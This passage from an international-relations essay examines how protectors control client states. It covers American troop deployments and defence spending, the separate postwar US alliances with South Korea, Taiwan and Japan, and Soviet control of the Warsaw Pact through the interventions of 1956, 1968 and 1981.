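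Lake thinks this happens because hierarchy's effect on the client is hard to separate from its effect on the whole region. If American authority over Honduras also makes Guatemala safer, a control for region will remove part of a real effect. His explanation is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if Latin American states had few wars with one another for reasons unrelated to the United States. Williams's models have no regional controls, so they do not help to choose between these explanations.

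The United States also chooses where to send its troops. It may prefer quiet, friendly countries that would spend little on defence anyway, in which case the index exaggerates the benefit of protection. But it also sends troops to dangerous places such as South Korea, where spending would be high without them, and this makes the index understate the benefit.

Clients may differ from other countries before they agree to subordination. *The Correlates of Subordination* (Wig, 2011) tested Lake's contracting theory by examining which pairs of allies between 1815 and 2003 gave the stronger state powers to restrict the weaker one. Most of the hypotheses Wig derived from the theory failed. Hierarchical terms were more likely when the stronger state had reason to fear entrapment, when the allies had different political institutions, when one had been the other's colony, and when they differed greatly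 in size and power.

The entrapment result fits the contracting theory. The failures count less against the theory because Wig had only rough measures of concepts such as the cost of governing a client. An old colonial administration may lower that cost, as the theory expects, but the control may also simply be left over from conquest. Former colonies and very small states probably have unusual military budgets with or without a protector. Williams controls for income, democracy and military capability but not for colonial history.

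Lake intends the index to capture authority that clients have granted, but it is better described as a measure of control, or at least of the opportunity for it, because it does not show whether clients consented. Panama ranked highest on security in 1995, six years after American troops overthrew its ruler. Panamanians may have accepted the American presence by then, but a count of soldiers per head cannot show whether they did. A Soviet version of the index for the 1970s would have put East Germany near the top, since it had a large Soviet garrison and its allies were mostly Moscow's allies too.

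### Troops in the client and troops next door

A client has less to fear from its neighbours if they also host American troops. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017), in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, used this idea to examine military spending between 1950 and 2005. They estimated how the number of American troops in a country and the average number in its neighbours together related to the share of GDP that the country spent on its military each year.

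Across all countries, more American troops were associated with lower military spending, but only where the neighbours also hosted American troops. This result came almost entirely from countries with no American alliance. If such a country's neighbours host about 150 American troops each on average, the coefficients that Allen and colleagues report imply that doubling its own number of American troops is associated with military spending lower by about 0.2 percent of GDP. Even among these countries, the association was no longer statistically significant after the Cold War.

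American allies outside NATO did not change their spending when more troops arrived. This fits poorly with Lake's account, because the group includes Japan, South Korea and much of Latin America, where he finds some of the clearest American hierarchies. The countries that did respond score nothing for an alliance in his index, so many of them barely count as clients. Allen and colleagues suggest that a treaty already gives an ally its security, while a country without one gets it only when troops arrive. They also caution that the difference between allies outside NATO and the other groups may not be statistically reliable. If the difference is real, exclusive alliances may explain the low defence spending in Lake's results better than troops do.

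NATO members, by contrast, spent more on their own forces when they received more American troops, provided their neighbours hosted more than about 3,000 on average. American pressure is one possible explanation. Washington wanted the Europeans to contribute, and each member had to explain any shortfall in a yearly review. Washington could also threaten to move its troops to another member, which was more believable when the neighbours already had suitable bases. Fear of the Soviet Union may also have led both Washington and its allies to increase their efforts at the same time. Allen and colleagues control for wars and disputes, but these are imperfect measures of how threatened a government feels.

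A protector can use its authority to push a client's military spending up or down, so low spending is not a dependable sign of hierarchy. Lake counts low spending as a benefit to the client, which has money left for other things, whereas Allen and colleagues use it to measure how much autonomy the client has given up. Both interpretations can be true, because a small army saves the client money but leaves it with little to fall back on if the protector proves unreliable.

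Egypt shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of troops in a single country. After its peace treaty with Israel in 1979, the number of American troops there rose from 136 to more than 1,000 in 1982. Its military spending, normally between 3.5 and 4.5 percent of GDP, was just over 1 percent in the 1990s. Allen and colleagues present this as an example of their theory, but peace alone could explain much of the fall, since Egypt had fought four wars with Israel.

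### Why clients join their protector's wars

Lake reads declarations of war as acts of respect for the protector, and he extends this reading to the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003. Henke (2017), in *The Politics of Diplomacy*, offers an explanation based on bargaining instead. American officials list possible partners, find out what each government wants, and persuade or pay it to take part. They rely mainly on the full set of diplomatic ties between the two countries, including those unrelated to defence, to learn what the government cares about and what they might offer it.

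Henke tested this on American-led coalitions before and after the end of the Cold War. In five statistical models, countries with more such ties to the United States were more likely to contribute. In the Korean War, Ethiopia and South Africa could bargain hard because they knew how badly Washington wanted their troops. In a memo from the Vietnam War, the American defence official John McNaughton wrote that he thought Australia would send another 2,000 soldiers without inducement. He listed Greece, Taiwan and the Philippines among the countries that might send troops in return for "cumshaw", slang for a gift or bribe, at an estimated cost of $300 million to $500 million.

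If a client believed it had a duty to fight, its protector should not have to pay it. The memo suggests that motives differed from one country to another, though Australia's willingness could have come from its own fear of communism in Asia as easily as from respect for American authority. Henke and Lake also partly explain different things. Henke studies how Washington obtains contributions to a coalition, while Lake's argument rests largely on declarations of war. A government might declare war out of deference and still demand payment for sending a battalion.

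### Dividing up the work

A client's autonomy depends more on what it buys than on how much it spends. When two allies each maintain a small version of every type of force, they duplicate much of their work. They could save money if one specialised in submarines and the other in transport aircraft, but specialisation is risky because each would then need the other to provide its forces when needed.

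Hierarchy may reduce this risk, according to Gannon's *Complementarity in alliances*, which examines the military capabilities of alliance members from 1970 to 2014. Gannon defines hierarchy as an unequal distribution of influence over an alliance's security decisions. The division of labour was clearer in more hierarchical alliances and in those whose members agreed about which threats they faced. Gannon argues that central decision-making makes coordination easier and leaves members less room to exploit one another. The evidence is again an association, and agreement about threats could itself make members more willing to let one state lead.

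This efficiency weakens a client's bargaining position in a way that its defence budget does not show. A country that has built only part of a military cannot easily fight without its allies, and acquiring the missing parts may take many years. Its outside option therefore gets worse as the alliance becomes more efficient, and the protector can ask for more when they next negotiate.

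## Separate alliances built for control: the United States in Asia

Lake's security index counts soldiers and allies but not the terms that restrict what a client may do. American officials negotiated such terms with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan between 1951 and 1954, and many of their papers are now public. They made a separate treaty with each government, whereas in Europe the United States had joined eleven other countries in a single alliance, NATO, in 1949. The political scientist Victor Cha argues that the United States chose separate alliances in Asia because they gave it more control over its allies.

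### The alliance dilemma

A state with an ally must decide how firmly to support it. Firm support reassures the ally but may also make it more aggressive, which raises the risk of entrapment. Holding back lowers that risk but gives each side more reason to fear abandonment by the other. Glenn Snyder (1984) calls this the alliance security dilemma in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*.

Restraining an ally is also risky because the protector's enemy learns of its promises too. Snyder notes that a firm, explicit commitment gives a state more leverage over its adversary, while a weak, ambiguous one gives it more leverage over its ally. A protector's threat to stay out of its ally's wars may restrain the ally but encourage the enemy to start one.

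Suppose a protector fears two equally damaging wars, one begun by the enemy and one by its own client. Under a firm guarantee, the chances are 5 percent and 15 percent, for a total of 20. Under a vague guarantee, the enemy is bolder and the client more careful, so the chances are 15 percent and 3 percent, for a total of 18, and the protector slightly prefers to be vague. If the protector then takes command of the client's army, and this cuts the client's risk under a firm guarantee from 15 percent to 4, the total falls to 9. Even if control removed the client's risk entirely, a vague guarantee would still leave a 15 percent chance of war begun by the enemy. A protector that controls its client can therefore make a firmer promise.

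Snyder developed the idea from Europe before 1914 and from NATO, and cautioned that alliances elsewhere worked somewhat differently. But the same tension appears in the American *Progress Report on NSC 170/1 Korea* (Staats, December 1954). The United States was withdrawing most of its combat troops, which made it less likely that South Korea could draw them into a war. The withdrawal also set off public protests by Koreans who feared abandonment, and it left fewer American soldiers to stop an attack by South Korea.

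### Cha's powerplay argument

In *Powerplay*, Victor Cha (2009) defines a "powerplay" as an unequal alliance that the stronger state designs to get as much control as possible over the weaker state's actions. His argument begins with Syngman Rhee and Chiang Kai-shek. Rhee, the president of South Korea, repeatedly promised to "march north" and unify Korea by force. Chiang, whose Nationalist government had fled to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, planned to retake the mainland. He kept troops on islands just off the Chinese coast and paid for guerrillas who raided China from Burma. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council as *Powerplay* (2016), Cha says President Eisenhower worried openly in meetings that Chiang wanted to pull the United States into a nuclear war with China.

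After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American officials increasingly believed in the domino theory, which held that if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. They expected to have to rescue even a reckless ally. In Cha's account, they therefore decided to commit themselves to Rhee and Chiang and to control them, instead of keeping their distance.

Separate alliances helped the United States control its clients because each one depended on Washington alone. The United States could reduce one client's aid without going through a committee, and the clients had no forum where they could combine against it. Cha says Eisenhower held back a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop funding the guerrillas in Burma. The book version of *Powerplay* generalizes that small states that want to restrain a great power do better in a joint institution, while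 a great power that wants to control small states does better allying with each one separately.

Cha argues that the United States chose a joint alliance in Europe because the risk of entrapment was smaller there. It had less fear that a small European ally would start a war with the Soviet Union, so it lost less by sharing decisions. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the United States can also exert control within a joint alliance, for example through NATO's American supreme commander.

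Japan needs a separate explanation because nobody expected it to attack its neighbours in the 1950s. It was the only country in the region that could become a great power again, and Cha argues that Washington wanted to decide what kind of power it would be. He accepts that American officials first tried to place Japan in a regional grouping, as they were doing with West Germany, and turned to a tight bilateral alliance when that failed.

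### The terms of the three alliances

Soon after the invasion of 1950, Rhee put South Korea's forces under the United Nations Command, which an American general led. The arrangement was to last as long as the war. When the fighting stopped, the United States made its continuation a condition of ratifying a defence treaty, according to The Diplomat's *The Variables of OPCON* (2025). ("OPCON" is short for operational control, the authority to direct forces in the field.)

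The two governments settled the matter in an Agreed Minute of November 1954. South Korea agreed to leave its forces under the UN Command's operational control while that command was responsible for defending the country, unless both governments agreed to change this. In return, it received up to $700 million in economic and military aid for one year, and support for armed forces of 720,000. A September draft, in the State Department's *Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief United Nations Command* (1954), provided for close American supervision of South Korea's military. The American commander would help review its budget and decide when its pilots were ready for jets. The United States would lend South Korea warships and could take them back at any time.

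Rhee never gave the written promise not to attack the North that Washington had asked for. American policy was to tell him that if he attacked, he would get no military support and all economic aid would stop at once. Staats reported that the command clause and a pledge to cooperate on unification in effect achieved what the written promise would have.

The December 1954 treaty with Taiwan covered attacks on Taiwan itself and the nearby Pescadores, but left it unclear whether the United States would defend the islands close to the Chinese coast. Separate notes dealt with Taiwan's own use of force. Dulles (1954), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, gives the draft the negotiators had agreed on. Under that draft, any use of force by either party from territory under Taipei's control would be "a matter of joint agreement", except in an emergency that was clearly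 self-defence. Forces the two had built up together could not leave Taiwan in numbers that would seriously weaken its defence unless both agreed.

The text of the notes bound both governments equally, and Dulles thought this would make Taipei happy to publish them. But in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, Dulles (1954) told Eisenhower that the Nationalists would not use force "without our agreement" and so could not involve the United States in a war with Communist China. This is the clearest evidence for Cha's view of what the terms were for.

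Japan's 1951 security treaty let the United States keep forces in the country after the occupation ended. Its second article barred Japan from granting bases, or rights to station or move troops, to any third country without American consent, a restriction similar to strategic denial in the Pacific islands. The treaty also allowed American forces to help put down large riots instigated from abroad at the Japanese government's express request, though *Powerplay* describes this as a right to act without Japan's consent. A new treaty in 1960 dropped both provisions and gave the United States a clear duty to defend Japan, which the 1951 treaty had lacked.

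| Client | What it gave | What it received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, 1953–54 | Operational control of its forces; American supervision of its military budget | A defence guarantee; up to $700 million in aid for a year; support for 720,000 troops |
| Taiwan, 1954 | An American veto over attacks on the mainland and over large troop movements off the island | A defence guarantee for Taiwan and the Pescadores; continued military aid |
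| Japan, 1951 | Bases; an American veto over bases for anyone else | American forces in the country, with no explicit duty to defend it until 1960 |

The guarantee to Taiwan could also end, because the treaty let either party leave on one year's notice (USC US-China Institute, 1954). The United States gave notice when it recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, and the treaty lapsed a year later.

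### Why there was no joint pact

The Korean and Taiwanese papers show that Washington wanted to restrain Rhee and Chiang, but not that it kept the alliances separate for that reason. Yasuhiro Izumikawa argues in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia* (2020) that this was not the reason.

Izumikawa's main evidence is that Washington kept seeking a joint pact after it had made the separate treaties. In December 1954, the month of the Taiwan treaty, Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a policy that called for a Western Pacific defence arrangement including the Philippines, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea "as soon as possible". Officials hoped that Asian allies would supply more of the soldiers and bear more of the cost. They wanted the pact even though they recognised that it might increase the risk of entrapment by Seoul or Taipei.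 The United States also pressed Japan and South Korea for years to establish normal relations, which they did only in 1965. Washington would hardly have made that effort if it had wanted its clients to have no ties except to itself.

The same documents are evidence against an explanation based on identity. In *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein argue that American leaders saw Europeans as members of their own community and Asians as alien or even inferior, and so were unwilling to form a joint alliance with Asians. Such attitudes may have affected how hard officials pushed for a pact or what terms they offered, but the documents show that officials still planned one.

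The allies themselves were a greater obstacle to a regional pact. When Dulles's delegation asked in February 1951 whether Japan would contribute to one, Japanese negotiators refused at once. In 1955 Japan's foreign minister offered to help defend American territory such as Guam, but his diplomats ruled out Korea and Taiwan, and Washington concluded that Japan's real aim was to get American troops out of the country. Rhee would not accept any pact that included Japan, Korea's former colonial ruler. He also turned down a defence treaty Chiang offered him in October 1953, arguing that it would have no practical effect and that the two countries should plan an offensive instead. Chiang was willing to join with Japan despite the damage it had done to China.

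Izumikawa summarises the four governments' preferences about a defensive pact, which would protect its members from attack, and an offensive one, which would also support campaigns to retake North Korea or mainland China.

| State | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Defensive pact | Separate alliances | Offensive pact |
| Japan | Separate alliances | Defensive pact | Offensive pact |
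| South Korea | Offensive pact | Separate alliances | Defensive pact |
| Taiwan | Offensive pact | Defensive pact | Separate alliances |

A pact needs every member's consent, so either Japan or South Korea could block the defensive pact that Washington wanted, and both preferred separate alliances to it. The United States and Japan would both have blocked an offensive pact. That left only separate alliances, although they were the first choice of just one of the four governments.

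The order of events made this outcome more likely. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea and Taiwan outside the line that the United States intended to defend. The United States then made its treaties in separate emergencies, with Japan during the Korean War, with South Korea when the war stopped, and with Taiwan after China began shelling the offshore islands in September 1954. Once Japan and South Korea had American guarantees, a pact with weaker neighbours would have added little to their security and might have obliged them to fight. South Korea also feared that closer ties with Japan would give the United States an excuse to leave. Taiwan, which had the weakest guarantee, remained the keenest on a joint pact.

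Cha agrees that American guarantees left the allies with little reason to deal with one another, so he and Izumikawa disagree mainly about how the system began. Izumikawa better explains why the alliances stayed separate, but Cha's argument is much stronger as an explanation of their terms. A State Department record of talks with Taiwan gives Cha's argument a little more support. The American negotiator, Walter Robertson, rejected Taipei's proposal for a standing council because it resembled NATO's arrangements and differed from other American treaties in Asia. Robertson also said that a two-party treaty did not need a council, so the refusal may have had more to do with precedent than with control.

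### What the clients could obtain

Rhee got his treaty by becoming a threat to the armistice. In April 1953 his government told Washington that it would cooperate with an armistice only in return for a defence pact. Eisenhower refused in May. On 18 June Rhee released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners whose return the communist side had demanded, which could have wrecked the talks. American officials considered arranging a coup against him, then offered a treaty in July. Izumikawa calls this *coercive binding*, in which a weak state with little to offer threatens to cause harm unless a stronger one commits itself. No document records Rhee's motive, but one of his diplomats later said the release was meant to show Washington what he could do.

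Cha's argument covers only part of this history. Washington did use the alliance to restrain Rhee, but at the time it would have preferred a neutral, unified Korea with no American troops. Rhee kept bargaining after the treaty was signed. In 1954 Washington offered over $100 million more in aid than it had planned for that year. Rhee also had a paragraph on unifying Korea "by all peaceful means" removed from the minute, though his government accepted the same position in a separate note.

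Chiang obtained less on paper but often did as he liked. In 1955 he refused an American request to withdraw from the offshore islands of Quemoy and Matsu, and then sent more troops there. Dulles called the decision "foolish" when China shelled the islands again in 1958. The 1954 notes let Washington veto an invasion of the mainland, which never came, but they did not stop Chiang from holding positions that could lead to war.

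Robert Keohane described this kind of influence more generally in *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971). Besides bargaining with the president and the State Department, small allies worked with American agencies that had a stake in the alliance, such as the military services, and appealed to Congress and the public. Snyder adds that Washington listened partly because it depended on its allies indirectly, to contain Soviet power, even though it did not need them to defend American territory. A client that Washington was unwilling to lose could threaten to collapse or to act rashly.

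Rhee's leverage was greatest in the summer of 1953, when he could still wreck the armistice and had no treaty to lose. It had shrunk by the end of 1954, when he had a guarantee and a large army that depended on American money and was under an American general's authority.

### How often protectors are drawn into war

Two studies suggest that allies rarely drag their protectors into wars, which makes such controls harder to justify. Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes entanglement, in which an alliance obliges a state to join a costly fight, from entrapment, in which the fight results from an ally's risky or aggressive policy. Kim argues that entrapment seldom happens because states write their treaties to avoid it, for example by promising help only against an unprovoked attack.

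Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) examines militarised disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010. Beckley found only five episodes in which alliances might have drawn the country in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, he argues, American leaders had other reasons to act, and allies sometimes held them back.

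These counts show that American alliances have not often led to unwanted wars, but they cannot show that the fear of entrapment was unfounded. If the limits on Rhee and Chiang worked, the wars those limits prevented do not appear in the counts. It is also hard to say whether a war was unwanted when a government believed in the domino theory and thought every ally's survival mattered to its own security.

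The later history of command in Korea suggests that restraining Seoul was a real motive for American control, but not a constant one. The Diplomat calls this motive the "control rod" logic, after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. In 1978 the two countries moved operational control to a joint headquarters, still under an American general, and in 1994 Seoul regained control in peacetime. By the mid-2000s American officials worried less about a rash South Korean attack, and they agreed to hand over wartime control in 2012. Then North Korea sank a South Korean warship in 2010, and that June the two presidents postponed the transfer to 2015. When the North shelled a South Korean island several months later, American officials opposed very forceful retaliation by Seoul. The second part of The Diplomat's *The Variables of OPCON* (2025) recounts how the allies replaced the 2015 date with a set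 of conditions in 2014.

South Korean governments asked for both delays. In the 1990s the country's military leaders had told the Americans they did not want wartime control while the North remained a threat, partly because they feared the United States would reduce its commitment once it no longer led. An American commander restrains South Korea, but also makes it harder for Washington to stay out of a war. The arrangement therefore reduces both the protector's fear of entrapment and the client's fear of abandonment, which helps explain why it has lasted so long.

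The patron's control does not remove the client's own fear of entrapment, or being drawn into the patron's wars. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) examine three crises between the United States and North Korea since the Cold War and argue that a weaker ally can fear entrapment and abandonment at the same time. South Korea coordinated with Washington while promoting peaceful alternatives, seeking support abroad and offering the North incentives to negotiate.

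### Links among the allies by 2026

Cha writes in an excerpt from *Powerplay* (2016) that American dominance "certainly delayed" the growth of ties among the allies. More of these ties have formed since the Cold War, at first in groups of three or four that Washington helped to organise. Japan has changed most. In 2014 its government reinterpreted the constitution to let Japanese forces fight alongside American ones even when Japan was not under attack. It has since signed agreements with Australia and the Philippines that let its forces operate in their territory and theirs in Japan.

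Japan and South Korea have moved more slowly. In 2019, during a dispute over history and trade, Seoul nearly ended an agreement to share military intelligence with Tokyo. In August 2023 the two countries and the United States promised at Camp David to consult one another about common threats, and that December they began sharing real-time warning data on North Korean missiles.

Izumikawa's theory predicts this pattern, since allies have more reason to cooperate with one another when they are less sure of American help. China's growing strength and President Trump's attacks on alliances have both added to their doubts. But the new ties supplement the old system more than they replace it. The Camp David promise commits the countries only to consult, and Japan and South Korea still have no treaty that obliges either to defend the other. If the United States withdrew, they could share intelligence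 and hold exercises with each other, but neither would have a new ally committed to its defense.

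## A coerced bloc: the Warsaw Pact

The Soviet Union formed the Warsaw Pact on 14 May 1955 by signing a treaty in Warsaw with Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania, shortly after West Germany joined NATO. This was Moscow's main treaty with its East European clients, but it contained no written controls like those the United States had over South Korea and Taiwan. The members were equals on paper, but Soviet officers ran the military command and Soviet troops invaded member states twice.

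### What the treaty promised

In the *Warsaw Pact Treaty* (1955), the eight governments promised not to threaten or use force in their international relations and to consult one another on all important questions of common interest. They also promised to respect each other's independence and stay out of each other's internal affairs. If anyone attacked a member in Europe, each of the others would help by whatever means it thought necessary. Other states could apply to join regardless of their social and political systems. The treaty barred members from joining alliances that conflicted with it and bound them for twenty years.

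More immediately, the treaty also gave Moscow another reason to keep its garrisons in Hungary and Romania, according to *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* (Kramer, 2025). Moscow had justified them by the need to supply its occupation troops in Austria, but the day after the signing in Warsaw, it agreed to withdraw those troops. Between 1956 and 1968 it made separate agreements with Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Romania and Czechoslovakia on stationing troops, which left the host countries paying much of the cost.

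### How Moscow exercised control

The members agreed in the treaty to create a joint military command. The *Statute of the Unified Command of the Member States* (1955), a confidential draft from that September, provided for a supreme commander who would direct training and joint exercises. It required each country's general staff to report on the size and readiness of its forces. But this command existed largely on paper until the 1960s, A. Ross Johnson writes in an essay for *Wartime Statutes*, the CIA's collection of declassified documents. Soviet planners had assumed since about 1950 that East European armies would fight under Soviet headquarters, with or without a treaty. A secret statute of March 1980, which only Romania refused to sign, put this in writing. It provided for East European forces to pass to the Soviet high command well before any fighting began.

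The CIA's *The Soviet Union's Control of the Warsaw Pact Forces* (1983) draws on many of the alliance's secret papers, which American intelligence had obtained. Officially an officer from any member state could become supreme commander, but only Soviet officers ever did. Soviet officers also headed every major section of the joint staff in Moscow. A Czechoslovak officer there could read papers about Czechoslovak forces but not about Polish or East German ones, so only the Soviet side saw the whole plan. The Hungarian leader János Kádár told the American ambassador that the alliance "is a single army". Ministers had to submit their speeches for alliance meetings six months in advance to a Soviet secretariat, which removed items from the agenda and wrote the final resolutions.

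The members' armies used mostly Soviet-designed weapons, which made the armies easier to combine but also left them reliant on Moscow for newer models and many spare parts. Kramer points out that, from the mid-1960s, all of them except Romania's trained mainly for an attack on Western Europe and spent little time practising the defence of their own territory. They were therefore poorly prepared to resist a Soviet invasion.

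The Soviet Union controlled its allies' politics through the communist parties. In June 1953, for example, the Soviet leaders summoned Hungary's ruler, Mátyás Rákosi, to Moscow and made him hand the post of prime minister to the more moderate Imre Nagy. Soviet advisers also worked inside Hungarian ministries and the political police. Horváth writes in *Once Again Sovereignty* that they directed these bodies while claiming to help them. The leaders of a client state therefore had to satisfy the Soviet party as well as their own.

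### Hungary in 1956

After Stalin's death in 1953, his successors allowed the clients somewhat more freedom. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced him in a secret speech, which weakened every leader who had imitated Stalin. In October Poland's party chose Władysław Gomułka, a communist whom the Stalinists had persecuted, as its leader. Khrushchev considered using troops but accepted Gomułka, who kept order and promised to remain loyal to the bloc.

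Events in Hungary began in much the same way. On 22 October students in Budapest demanded free speech and the withdrawal of Soviet troops. When a demonstration the next day turned violent, Hungary's own leaders asked Moscow to intervene, and it sent in roughly 30,000 soldiers. The protests became a revolt against the Soviet presence. Nagy, who had lost office in 1955, returned as prime minister. He dissolved the security police and asked the troops to leave, and on 28 October Moscow agreed to pull them back if he could restore order.

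Two days later Nagy announced a multi-party system and a coalition government. On 1 November he declared Hungary neutral and withdrew it from the pact. Soviet forces launched a second, much larger attack on 4 November. Estimates of their strength range from about 60,000 to 200,000 troops. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died, and some 200,000 Hungarians fled, out of a population of just under ten million. The new government under Kádár executed more than 200 people, including Nagy.

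In *The Multilateralisation of Soviet Bloc Security*, Laurien Crump (2016) argues that the end of one-party rule caused the Soviet invasion of Hungary, which historians have often attributed to Hungary's attempt to leave the alliance. Nagy declared neutrality after he had learned that Soviet troops were coming, hoping to gain support from the United Nations, so the declaration did not trigger the invasion. The Soviet leaders may still have cared about the alliance, since they could easily have guessed that an elected Hungarian government would leave it.

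Khrushchev consulted the leaders of Poland, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, as well as those of Yugoslavia and China, and none of them opposed the attack on Hungary. Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia were even willing to send troops. These governments feared that the revolt would spread to their own countries. But Khrushchev did not call a meeting of the Warsaw Pact, whose members had promised not to interfere in each other's affairs.

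### Czechoslovakia in 1968

Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak party in January 1968. His government lifted censorship, allowed public criticism of the party's past and promised a freer form of socialism. Unlike Nagy, he didn't propose to leave the Warsaw Pact or give up the party's leading role. The East German, Polish and Bulgarian leaders nevertheless favoured military action as early as March, because they feared similar demands at home. Kádár tried to mediate, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was still discussing a political settlement with him in the week before the invasion.

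On the night of 20 August, troops from the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria entered Czechoslovakia. East Germany sent only a liaison unit, after Gomułka and Czechoslovak hardliners had warned Brezhnev that German combat troops would cause a backlash. By common estimates, the force began with around 200,000 soldiers and grew to about 500,000. The Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks. By the end of the year, the invaders had killed more than 130 civilians. Dubček lost his post in April 1969. The Soviet Union also gained a permanent garrison in Czechoslovakia, where it previously had none.

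At the last minute, Moscow took control of the invasion of Czechoslovakia away from the pact's supreme commander and gave it to the Soviet high command. Crump reads this as an attempt to avoid even the appearance of a Warsaw Pact invasion, because the treaty made such an act harder to justify. Kramer attributes it to the Soviet defence minister, who disliked the commander and did not want him to get the credit. Kramer also emphasises the pact's role before the invasion, when its commander organised exercises to intimidate the Czechoslovaks. Both accounts suggest that the joint command was useful to Moscow but not essential.

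The Soviet government then justified itself by arguing that the weakening of socialism in one country harmed all other socialist countries, which therefore had a duty to intervene. Westerners called this the Brezhnev Doctrine. Each party could choose its own road to socialism but was "not free to deviate" from Marxist-Leninist principles, and Moscow decided what counted as deviation. The members had offered in 1955 to admit states with any political system, but now they could not change their own. The idea was already present in a declaration of 30 October 1956, in which Moscow offered to discuss withdrawing its troops from Hungary but also called it a sacred duty to guard the country's communist achievements.

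### Poland in 1980 and 1981

The Polish challenge came from workers, who formed Solidarity, a trade union independent of the party, after strikes in the summer of 1980. It grew to around ten million members. In late August 1980 the Soviet leadership authorised the mobilisation of 100,000 soldiers in case it decided to send troops into Poland. Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak forces mobilised in December and again in April 1981, but did not enter Poland. Meanwhile the pact's supreme commander, Viktor Kulikov, travelled repeatedly to Warsaw to press Poland's leaders to suppress Solidarity themselves.

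General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December 1981, using Polish soldiers and police. His government interned about 10,000 people over the following year, and police shot dead nine miners at the Wujek colliery. Soviet leaders got the crackdown they wanted without having to fight Poland, which had the bloc's second-largest army.

It is uncertain whether Moscow would have invaded if Jaruzelski had failed. Crump concludes that by then the Soviet leaders wanted to avoid an invasion at all costs. At a Politburo meeting on 10 December, the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, argued against sending troops even if Solidarity came to power. Kramer thinks the Soviets might still have invaded if martial law had led to civil war and put Soviet soldiers in Poland at risk. The record of the meeting cannot settle the question, because the Politburo had not yet faced that choice. The Polish leadership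 had to plan without knowing what Andropov had said, so the threat of invasion could still influence them even if Moscow would have preferred not to carry it out.

### Where coercion stopped

The Soviet Union never invaded Albania or Romania, although both defied it for years. Albania sided with China against the Soviet Union, stopped taking part in the pact in 1961 and formally left in September 1968. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, publicly condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia and sent no troops. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its garrison from Romania in 1958, which made such independence easier.

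| Case | Change the client made | Communist monopoly on power | Soviet response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 1956 | A more independent leader | Kept | Threat of force, then acceptance |
| Hungary, 1956 | Multi-party government, then neutrality | Abandoned | Invasion |
| Albania, 1961–68 | Alignment with China, then exit | Kept | Broken relations, no invasion |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Free press and political reform | Kept, but Moscow doubted it would last | Invasion |
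| Romania, from the mid-1960s | Independent foreign and military policy | Kept | Pressure, no invasion |
| Poland, 1980–81 | Independent trade union | Under challenge | Mobilisation and pressure for martial law |

Crump concludes that clients could gain considerable independence as long as the communist party stayed firmly in control. Geography is another possible explanation. Hungary and Czechoslovakia lay on the bloc's western edge, while Albania had no border with any other member and Romania had none with a NATO country. Johnson similarly points out that Poland, unlike Romania, was central to Soviet war plans. Poland in 1956 is the best test of the two explanations. It lay on the main route to Germany, yet Moscow accepted Gomułka once he had shown that the party remained in charge. This favours Crump's view, although Gomułka had also promised to stay in the alliance, and no distant client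 gave up one-party rule before 1989.

The smaller members also gained some influence inside the pact. In a doctoral thesis on the 1960s, Crump argues that disputes over Germany and with China turned the alliance into a forum where these members could bargain with Moscow and sometimes change its policy. Kramer agrees that they had considerable influence on diplomacy, especially after reforms in 1969 and 1976 gave them a greater voice, but finds they had much less on military questions.

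East European governments could still bargain over military spending. When Kulikov asked Poland to raise certain military spending by 200 percent for the years 1981 to 1985, Polish officials got the figure down to about 34 percent. The CIA doubted that Poland would meet even that, since East European governments had missed such targets before. Poland had room to bargain, even with a staff that served Soviet interests, because Moscow could hardly invade over a defence budget.

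### The subsidy debate

The bloc may also have cost Moscow money in later decades. In the first decade after the war, the Soviet Union clearly gained, taking reparations, factories and cheap goods from Eastern Europe. The economist Paul Marer put the total at about $14 billion, roughly the size of American aid to Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union was selling its clients oil and other raw materials below world prices and paying much more for their machinery and consumer goods than Western buyers would have.

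The oil discount came mainly from the bloc's pricing formula, which from 1975 used the average world price over the previous five years. Suppose oil sold for $10 a barrel for four years and then jumped to $30. The average is $14, so in the next year a client would save $16 a barrel if the world price stayed at $30. If the world price later fell below the five-year average, the client would overpay.

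In the early 1980s, the economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous estimated that Moscow's total subsidy was roughly $20 billion a year around 1980. They argued that Moscow was paying for loyalty and military advantage, and noted that East Germany, on the front line, received a great deal while Romania received little. This is close to Morrow's trade of security for autonomy, except that the protector also provides money.

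Critics disputed both the size of the subsidy and the motive for it. The size depends heavily on the quality of East European goods, for which the bloc had no real market prices. When a client traded machines listed at $100 million for $100 million of oil, the subsidy was $50 million if Western buyers would have paid $50 million for the machines, but only $10 million if they would have paid $90 million. Marrese and Vaňous assumed the goods would have sold at large discounts in the West, and economists who assumed smaller discounts got much lower totals.

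Josef Brada argued that the pattern of apparent subsidies reflected what each country traded more than how loyal it was. Any country that bought Soviet fuel with machinery, as East Germany did on a large scale, would appear to receive a subsidy. Franklyn Holzman compared the bloc to a customs union that had cut its members off from better trading partners. Without Soviet control, East European firms might have sold to the West and made better goods. A client could receive cheap oil and still be poorer than it would have been outside the bloc, because Moscow had worsened the client's alternatives.

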